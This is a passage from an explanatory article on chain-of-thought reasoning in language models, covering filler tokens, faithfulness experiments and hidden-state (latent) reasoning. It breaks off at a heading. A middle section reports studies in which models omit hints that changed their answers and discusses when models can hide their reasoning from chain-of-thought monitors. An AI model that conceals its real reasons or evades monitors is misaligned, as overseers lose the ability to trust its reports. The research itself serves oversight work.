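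Compounding errors might explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 31 moves about 73% of the time and 255 moves about 8% of the time, which looks like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle, with the discs relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, much as expected if errors accumulate.

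But a constant error rate can't explain everything. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed within 50 with 12. If only the number of moves mattered, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical article in Communications of the ACM, conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 8 discs. But it argued that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence should be at least as dependable.

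Comparable tests in 2026 found that newer models still fail, but at higher levels of difficulty. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Apple's original subjects, collapsed at much lower levels on most puzzles. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. The test still counted incomplete or unreadable answers as collapses, so Lawsen's criticism partly applies to it too.

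*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reported valid plans of more than 200 steps, about the length of the 8-disc solution that the earlier models had failed to produce. The researchers also disguised the tasks by replacing meaningful names, to stop models relying on familiar examples. In the four kinds of task that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise from training, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when they were disguised, though it had to reason for longer. GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to solving none. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models only repeat familiar patterns. None of these tests covers the GPT-6 generation, so they don't show where the limit is now.

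### What this means for reasoning as a general route

Longer reasoning helps a great deal when a model can break a problem into steps, do each step reliably and write down what the next one needs. Much of mathematics, programming and planning can be handled this way, and apparently so can some commonsense questions. Longer reasoning helps much less when the model has misread a picture, and it can do harm when a quick judgement is better than one the model has to justify in words. It is therefore not a fully general route to capability, and a lab has to improve the underlying model to fix those weaknesses.

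A model can hand long, exact procedures to a program instead of working through them in text. Sprague and colleagues found that a solver executed plans better than chain of thought did, and the models Lawsen tested could write code for a puzzle whose solution was too long to list. As models use more tools, the most valuable part of their reasoning may be deciding what to run and checking the result, and they may spend fewer tokens on calculations that software does perfectly.

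Raising the effort setting increases both computation and the number of words written, so the gains from higher effort can't show whether the computation should be done in text.

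## Whether the written words do the work

To find out whether the words matter, researchers have to change or remove them while keeping the model and the question the same. There are three main explanations of what the words do, and each predicts a different result from these tests. The words may carry intermediate results, as the written "3" does in the cafeteria problem. The extra tokens may just let the network do more computation, whatever the tokens are. Or the text may only explain an answer the model had already reached.

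| What the text does | Model answers at once | Dots replace the steps | Someone inserts a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries intermediate results | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Answer usually changes |
| Gives room to compute | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Answer usually stays the same |
| Explains an answer already reached | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Answer usually stays the same |

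A single chain can do more than one of these things, and the balance varies with the task and the model.

### Replacing the steps with dots

Adding dots before the answer did not improve the accuracy of Google's LaMDA in 2022. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the same with a 175-billion-parameter model. They replaced its chains of thought with rows of dots, some as long as the longest of 100 chains it had written for the same question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and on some it fell slightly.

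Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use a row of dots, or "filler tokens", to help it solve some tasks. They trained a small four-layer network on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which it reads a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether the digits of any three strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The strings 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of 12 strings, networks that had a row of dots before the answer scored 100%, while networks that answered immediately scored 66%, which was close to guessing, even after five times as much training.

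Dots can help here because the work splits into independent parts. In one layer, the network can add a different pair of strings at each dot. In the next, it can check at every dot whether some third string completes that pair. At the final position, it then only needs to detect whether any check succeeded.

Networks trained on dots alone did not learn to do this. They needed a mixture in which half the examples had the pair sums written out. When the written examples had steps that depended on earlier ones, eight of nine training runs still failed to use the dots.

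Filler tokens don't give a model more sequential steps for a calculation such as following the five cups one swap at a time. When the model writes out the cups' arrangement, it can feed that result back into its first layer. A dot can't carry a result back this way, because it is the same token whatever the network has computed. The hidden states at the dot do contain results, but later tokens can use them only in higher layers. A thousand dots therefore give a 94-layer model a thousand more positions to compute at in parallel, but the calculation can still pass through only 94 layers in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC0 even if the number of filler tokens grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

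Recent large models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit this discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, who found that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that linked three facts. Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in open models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, it raised the score only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question did not help, because the model had not yet read the question.

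Brauer and colleagues also examined what the network was computing at the dots by translating its hidden states into the words or numbers they most resembled. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. To test whether the model used these values, they replaced the hidden states at the dots with those from a different question. On Mozart-type questions with 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time.

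On the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order as when the model answered immediately, from lower layers to higher ones. But in a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The theory predicts this pattern if filler spreads one pass over more positions, although the comparison covers only one task and relies on averaged heat maps.

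*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a filler test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. The testers told Astra to give its answer as the first token, added the numbers from 1 to N after each question as filler, and confirmed that it wrote no hidden reasoning. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for three of the tasks.

| Task | Score without filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
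|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

Counting to 500 adds no information about a mathematics problem, so the 12-point gain is good evidence that Astra can use extra tokens purely for additional computation. However, the gain stops growing at about 500 tokens, whereas o1's accuracy kept rising as it used more computation for written reasoning. Some of the other tasks could not have shown a gain because Astra already scored 99% or more on them. The drop on the scheming task suggests that filler can also distract a model.

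### Changing what the steps say

Lanham and colleagues also tested what happens when the steps contain a mistake. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They used a language model to change the 24% to 20% partway through the working, then let the original model continue. The altered figure led it to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and then to choose 4.67%.

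The model relied on its steps much more in some tests than in others. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed its answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and the model could already answer between 82% and 96% of the questions correctly without any steps. Larger models relied on their steps less on most of the tasks. Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that the specific phrasing contained hidden information useful to the model.

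*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished chain tends to read the answer off the text rather than follow the steps again. In some experiments, researchers corrupt the middle of a chain but leave its last line alone, so they could wrongly conclude that the steps never mattered. Lanham and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the inserted mistake. Another solution is to interrupt the model while it is writing. When researchers stopped two small Qwen models after each step of a GSM8K problem and asked for the answer, the models could rarely give it early on, and their accuracy improved gradually as the steps accumulated.

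The intermediate results in a chain of thought may matter much more than the sentences around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that performance on tasks such as long multiplication hardly changed when researchers deleted everything except numbers and symbols from the chains. The researchers then replaced entire numbers with single special tokens that have no meaning in English. This worked better than ordinary written steps for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another task, where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

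The most surprising result comes from training models on the wrong steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program had explored it, and a correct path. They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

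Networks trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the type used in training. Those trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3%. On a second type of maze, with open, cave-like spaces, the networks trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct records.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the steps more accurate. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% for the cave-maze network that had learned from correct records, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

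A search through another maze contains no results about the current one, so the shuffled records probably worked much like filler. As Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suggest that a consistent format mattered more than correct content.

The maze result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy fell to chance when random tokens replaced a finished chain. But their models had learned to store results in the text, and their task required a long series of steps that depended on earlier ones, which a maze of fixed size may not require. The maze networks had also never learned English, although Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, gave broadly similar results after training on the same kinds of data. The maze experiment shows that meaningful steps are unnecessary for some tasks, not that models never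 use what they write.

### Answers reached before the first step

If a chain of thought only explains an answer, that answer should be detectable inside the network before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in five models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began and averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then used the difference between the two averages to predict the model's answers to new questions.

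They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen "yes" case ranked above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. When the models judged whether a social action was acceptable or a historical statement contained an anachronism, the scores were at least 0.988. On logical deduction they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing steps also helped most on this task, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models had apparently made the easy judgements before writing any steps, but still had to work through the logical deductions.

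The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This changed many answers, and the reasoning often changed to match. One model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

A model can still change an answer it reached early. When Cox and colleagues substituted a misleading chain of thought, every model changed its correct answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, although this was the task where the models needed steps least. Pushing the hidden states also had a much weaker effect in a reasoning model the team tested, so the results from small models may not carry over fully.

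Studies disagree about when models decide what to do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether reasoning models would use a tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Altering the hidden states changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model choosing whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, predictions from the hidden states scored at most 0.68, hardly better than predictions from the text of the question. The score rose to 0.976 only at the end.

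Even an accurate prediction made mid-chain can be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that the final answer was undetectable 16 tokens before the model first wrote it but easy to detect one token before. An accurate prediction may therefore mean only that the model is about to write a particular word. This is less of a problem for Cox and colleagues, who took their measurements before the chain began.

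### Whether the text mentions what changed the answer

Other experiments test faithfulness, the extent to which a chain of thought reports what determined the answer. Researchers usually add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Their prompts, for example, attributed an answer to an authority figure or included sample questions in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations didn't mention the added feature.

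In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The six kinds of hint included a Stanford professor's opinion, a grading program that revealed the answer, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

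Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that gave someone's opinion 53.9% of the time. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer misses most of them. These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

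Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments each time. Models trained to reason did this less often than others, but still did it.

### Text as computation and text as rationalisation

A model can use something as simple as a professor's opinion without writing anything down, and *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that this explains many of the failures. When a model has already worked out its answer internally, its chain of thought is a rationalisation and can omit or misstate the real reason without affecting the answer. But if the model needs the text to work out the answer, the chain is part of the computation,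 and leaving out a necessary result would make the answer worse. In that case, as Brauer and colleagues summarise the argument, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get significant help.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It chose mathematics problems that the models had failed all ten times they tried, and required whole-number answers so that guessing would rarely work. It then gave the models clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue stated the answer. In a harder one, an email contained a riddle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply said to add 4 to the solution. The model had to work out that 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 4 = 15 before it could use the clue.

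The researchers measured how well each model could solve a clue without writing steps. Of 21,272 responses that used clues too hard to solve that way, only three had a chain of thought that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been decisive, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of those where the model had solved the problem itself. It did almost as well when the clues were easy, even though the models often didn't mention them.

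METR reached these results partly by using a less demanding definition of faithfulness. If a chain counted as faithful only when it mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored most of them. Still, the results fit the distinction well. A model that needs the text for a calculation usually has to show it, though the text may omit where the numbers came from.

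*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer, yet a monitor still missed what it was meant to detect. A model can need to write some text to reach an answer without needing to write down every fact relevant to the monitor. For instance, it could work through a calculation in full without writing down why it chose that method.

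The text could also be essential to the model and still mislead a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) separates "reasoning tokens", which carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, from "reasoning text", which is the meaning of those tokens when read as English. The state the tokens carry can differ from their English meaning, just as arbitrary symbols could record the order of the cups.

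Whether a chain of thought is computation or rationalisation also depends on how capable the model is. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 28% on algebra problems without steps and 43% with them, so it often needed the text. Astra now solves 77% of a set of competition problems without writing any steps. If it writes a chain of thought for a problem it can solve without one, its answer could be right even if the chain is wrong or incomplete.

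## Reasoning in hidden states instead of text

A model that can record the order of the cups in arbitrary symbols might not need symbols at all. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation carried out in the network's hidden states rather than in text. Researchers have built it in two main ways. One feeds the final hidden state back into the network in place of the next word. The other runs the same layers several times before the model writes each word.

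### The case against words

A model writes each token by choosing one entry from its vocabulary. With 130,000 entries, the choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, because 17 yes-or-no answers can single out one of 131,072 possibilities. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes models that make this choice from a hidden state of 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the hidden state takes up 24,576 bits, more than 1,400 times as much as one token.

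This ratio greatly overstates what a model loses by writing a word. Many of those bits are fine detail that the network doesn't need. Wang's team added small random errors to the hidden states during training, which slightly improved the models' performance. An ordinary model also computes its hidden states entirely from text it has already read, so they hold no facts that the text lacks. Passing them on only saves the work of computing them again. Later tokens can still use much of that work in their higher layers, and only what returns to the lowest layer has to pass through text.

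Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that most words in a chain of thought only make the sentences fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. This is consistent with the arithmetic experiments in which deleting the words hardly affected performance. Writing also commits a model to one next step, whereas a hidden state might keep several open. And some kinds of thinking, such as imagining how a shape would look from behind, are hard to put into words.

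Hao's team also cited brain-imaging studies in which language regions stayed largely inactive while people reasoned, and a 2024 *Nature* article by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. This work is good evidence that human thought does not depend on language, although people do use pen and paper for long calculations. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting text.

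Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has raised a broader objection to word-by-word generation. Hao and colleagues cite his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in arguing that hard problems usually require planning and search, which are difficult for a system that produces one token after another. LeCun proposed a machine that plans using an internal model of the world. Replacing words with hidden states would address only part of his objection, since the model would still produce its steps one at a time.

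### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao's team, most of them at Meta, called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works like this:

> question → all layers → hidden state → all layers → hidden state → … → answer in words

A marker after the question switches the model into hidden mode. In this mode, the hidden state from the network's last layer becomes the next input, in place of a word. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to writing.

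Nobody can write out the correct hidden states for a model to copy, so the researchers first trained the model to write out every step of a solution. For mathematics, they then replaced the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, using two hidden steps for each, until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the text after the hidden steps, so it could use those steps in whatever way helped. When they skipped the gradual stages and trained with hidden steps from the start, the model solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered directly.

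The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tests included GSM8K and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles the team designed. Each ProsQA puzzle lists many statements of the form "every X is a Y" about invented categories and asks which of two categories something belongs to.

| What the model does before answering | GSM8K (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
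| Nothing | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Feeds back hidden states (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Reads blank "pause" tokens, after the same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Nothing, after similar gradual training | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Written chain of thought did clearly better than Coconut on GSM8K, although it used 25 tokens per problem and Coconut used about 8, counting hidden steps. On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written chain of thought.

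To find out why, the researchers switched the model back to words partway through and checked which category it would name next. In one puzzle, after one hidden step, it gave its highest probability, 33%, to the category "lempus". After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which lay on a different branch. They concluded that a hidden step can hold several routes at once, so the model can explore them all and drop the bad ones later, whereas a model that writes its steps has to pick one immediately.

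The last two rows of the table cast doubt on this explanation. Pause tokens, like a row of dots, can't carry a set of candidate routes back to the first layer. Yet models with pause tokens scored within half a point of Coconut on ProsQA, and models with nothing in that position scored only 1.5 points below Coconut. Most of the gain seems to have come from the gradual training.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether models need their hidden reasoning steps. They retrained models using Coconut and a related method, CODI. CODI trains a model to reason in written steps and in hidden ones at the same time, and makes its hidden states in the two modes more alike at a key token. They then cut the hidden reasoning short and asked for the answer. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models rarely needed any of their six hidden steps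 to reach the same answer they gave with all six. Models that wrote their steps needed between 47% and 98% of them, depending on the test.

A further experiment trained single models to answer directly, through written steps or through hidden steps, so all three modes shared the same training. On the two logic tests, Coconut's hidden steps gave the same accuracy as answering directly, and CODI's were within 0.4 points of it. The models could still be doing some kind of search while reading the question, but they didn't need the hidden steps to get the result that had made those steps look superior to text.

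The hidden steps did matter on arithmetic problems, where the researchers could compare GPT-2 with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model with about 1 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Direct answer (%) | Written steps (%) | Coconut (%) | CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 16.8 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0 | 74.2 | 98.0 | 81.6 |
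| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |

Coconut compared less well with written reasoning on the larger model. Its deficit on arithmetic grew from 8.5 points to 23.7, and its lead on ProsQA shrank from 23.8 points to 2.4. Some of the arithmetic deficit may be due to how the model was retrained, since the CODI paper reported 45.3% for Coconut on the same test with Llama, but that figure is still well below the score for written reasoning. CODI came within 3.4 points of written steps while using fewer than half as many tokens. Its results suggest that hidden steps can replace short written calculations with a small loss of accuracy.

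All of these models are small by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) rebuilt both methods on Qwen3-4B to study cause and effect among the hidden steps, but even that model has only about 4 billion parameters. The problems are also short, with at most eight steps in the arithmetic set. These experiments therefore can't show what hidden steps would do on problems that take a current reasoning model thousands of tokens.

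In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sequence of steps with a small additional network that produces all the hidden vectors in one pass, after which the main model answers. They report better results than Qwen3's built-in system for switching between thinking and answering directly. Producing the vectors in parallel makes the method efficient, but it also means the method can't replace a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

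### Sending back a word and a hidden state together

A model can use text and hidden states together. The full-bandwidth transformer writes a word at every step, and its next input combines that word with the hidden state that produced it. The hidden state supplies the content, and the word controls how strongly each number in the hidden state comes through. What the top layers have computed can therefore return to the bottom of the network without being converted into words.

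Wang and colleagues checked whether the lower layers could access this work. They gave a model two counts, followed by lines of irrelevant updates, and looked in its hidden states for signs of whether the counts matched. In ordinary use, the input to the first layer held almost no trace of the answer. With feedback, a simple classifier could identify the answer from that input 99.6% of the time. The team warned that this shows the information is available, not that the model uses it.

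Better evidence comes from turning the feedback on and off in the same trained model. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens and then tuned to follow instructions, alongside ordinary models of the same size.

| Test | Feedback off (%) | Feedback on (%) | Ordinary model, same data (%) | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
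| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Feedback improved results on all four tests and slowed the generation of each token by only about 2%. On mathematics, the model did slightly better than an ordinary one trained on two and a half times as much text. But training it took about 50% more computation than training an ordinary model on the same data, so the fourth column somewhat overstates its advantage.

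If hidden states do some of the reasoning, the model should need fewer words. Before instruction tuning, and with no worked examples in the prompt, it often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on. The effect weakened when the prompt included examples or after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the examples came from models that reason entirely in text, so learning from them taught the model to write out every step again, but they have not tested this. Even before tuning, the reductions were sometimes small. In one set of results, the median MATH-500 solution fell from 486 tokens to 467, while the median HumanEval answer grew from 96 to 108.

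Another of their experiments suggests that the hidden channel carried much less information than its size would allow. They took four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal record from the text alone. Each pass over the text lets hidden information travel one token further, so rebuilding a long private calculation would take hundreds of passes. After only three, the reconstruction predicted the same next token as the original record 99.88% of the time. In this model, the hidden states seem to have added recent detail to the written reasoning without running a separate line of thought. Wang and colleagues still warn that the design makes chains of thought harder to monitor, because more computation happens between readable steps.

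### Running the same layers again

A looped model does its extra work before it writes each word:

> text so far → first layers → middle layers → same middle layers again → … → last layers → next word

The idea of running the same layers repeatedly goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first convert the text into hidden states. A block of four layers then repeatedly updates a second set of hidden states, which starts out random. On every repetition, the block receives its previous output together with the converted text, so the question isn't lost along the way. Two final layers turn the result into a word. With 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers perform as much computation as 132 layers used once each.

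During training, the researchers varied the number of repetitions at random, averaging about 32, so that users could choose how many to run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Huginn scored 23.0% with 4 repetitions, about what guessing would score, 32.5% with 8 and 38.2% with 32. On an easier test of everyday common sense, it came close to its best score with only about 8. On GSM8K, it solved nothing with one repetition and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strict the grading was about answer format. Huginn also wrote out its steps in that test, so the repetitions supplemented chain of thought rather than replacing it.

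Looping seems to help more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Repeating layers gives a network more computation but no more parameters in which to store facts. On another science test, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the researchers supplied a relevant fact with each question, while most of the ordinary models in the comparison gained less.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 9–10% for the looped version, but the looped version used far more computation per token. The team estimates that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. On that basis, the whole run used about as much computation as training OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as many tokens.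 OLMo 2 solved 62–66% of the GSM8K problems. It had better training data, so the difference can't all be due to looping, but Huginn is not evidence that looping is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

Companies have since trained looped models on much more text.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 2, then 4 repeated about 32 times, then 2 | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion |
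| Ouro (2025) | 48, all run 4 times | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 22, all run twice | 3 billion, excluding the vocabulary | 28 trillion |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that its Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, match other models with up to 12 billion. It attributes this to better use of knowledge, since the models could not store more of it. The comparison is by parameter count, but running every layer four times takes about four times as much computation as running it once. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of running extra loops at answer time as unreliable, particularly in Ouro.

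Nanbeige4.2-3B comes from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. Before tuning, it scored 92.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for its unlooped predecessor, but the company had also enlarged and improved the training data. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), going beyond two passes brought little further improvement, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. The company evidently did not expect a second pass through the model's 22 layers to make written reasoning unnecessary, because it went on to use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in text, then added a stage to keep its chains of thought from getting too long.

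The number of loops has fallen as the training runs have grown, from about 32 to 4 and then 2. Running 22 layers twice gives a depth of 44, less than half that of Qwen3-235B, which doesn't loop. In theory, looping can replace written steps only if the number of loops grows with the problem, so a model that always loops twice can't replace them.

Some designs do vary the number of repetitions. Huginn can stop early when another repetition would barely change its prediction. With early stopping, it ran an average of 3.5 more repetitions on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, describes another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a small component learns how many repetitions each token should get. Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested, but at larger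 sizes it caught up and often did better. Raschka also thinks GPT-6 Astra probably uses looping, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Extra loops also take up memory. For each token, a model stores some results from every layer to reuse when it processes later tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that this store normally grows in proportion to the number of loops. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one store between both passes, which halved the memory but made the model worse.

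The most striking successes for hidden reasoning are on puzzles such as Sudoku, which are easier to work through on a grid than in words. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews small networks that repeatedly refine a hidden draft of a solution. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples. It reliably solved very hard Sudoku puzzles on which the text-based systems in the comparison failed completely. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual patterns, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% at its high setting. But these networks are specialised, and each puzzle has a single correct solution that training can steer the draft towards. Ge and Liao leave open whether the approach would work for language, where there are many acceptable answers.

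### Looping on an equal budget

Most studies give the looped model extra computation and report that it did better. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, tested how much of this advantage remains when the looped and non-looped models have nearly the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. It used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts but use only a few for each token.

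The researchers run the middle half of the layers twice and offset the extra computation by making the network narrower. In one pair of models, they shrank the hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. That also reduced the number of parameters, so they raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288 to compensate. The two models then differed by about 3% in computation and less than 1% in parameters.

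They trained 16 such pairs, with up to 54 billion parameters, and the looped model predicted unseen text better in every pair. They fitted curves to these results and estimated that looping needs 6.8–10.0% less training computation to reach the same accuracy at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 14.7–18.0% less at 10²¹, depending on the proportion of experts in use. These estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1% to 22% for the 10.0% figure and 8% to 25% for the 14.7% figure. The saving appears to grow with scale, but the largest run used only about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and they say that predicting results at 10²⁵ would require training runs of that size.

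Two passes worked better than three or four, because each extra pass forced the network to become narrower. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) kept model size fixed while testing up to 32 loops on models with 70 million to 500 million parameters. Even then, each additional loop helped less, until performance got worse.

Other comparisons with equal computation favoured ordinary models over looped ones. According to *SMELT*, Schwethelm and colleagues found that running a block r times is worth about as much as having r^0.46 different blocks. Four passes therefore take as much computation as four blocks but are worth only about 1.9. *SMELT* suggests that the looped models may have done worse because they had fewer parameters, not because looping itself is flawed. Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models predicted text less well than ordinary ones given the same computation, but did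 better than expected on reasoning tasks. A November 2026 review, *Looped Transformers*, does not rank the methods because the experiments' settings differ too much.

A saving of 7% to 18% is useful when a training run is expensive, but it is about what one would expect from a good improvement in network design, and far smaller than the gains reasoning models get from writing thousands of tokens. *SMELT* measured text prediction and standard benchmarks, so its results are evidence that looping makes a network somewhat better, but they don't show whether looping could replace a chain of thought.

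### Turning hidden steps back into words

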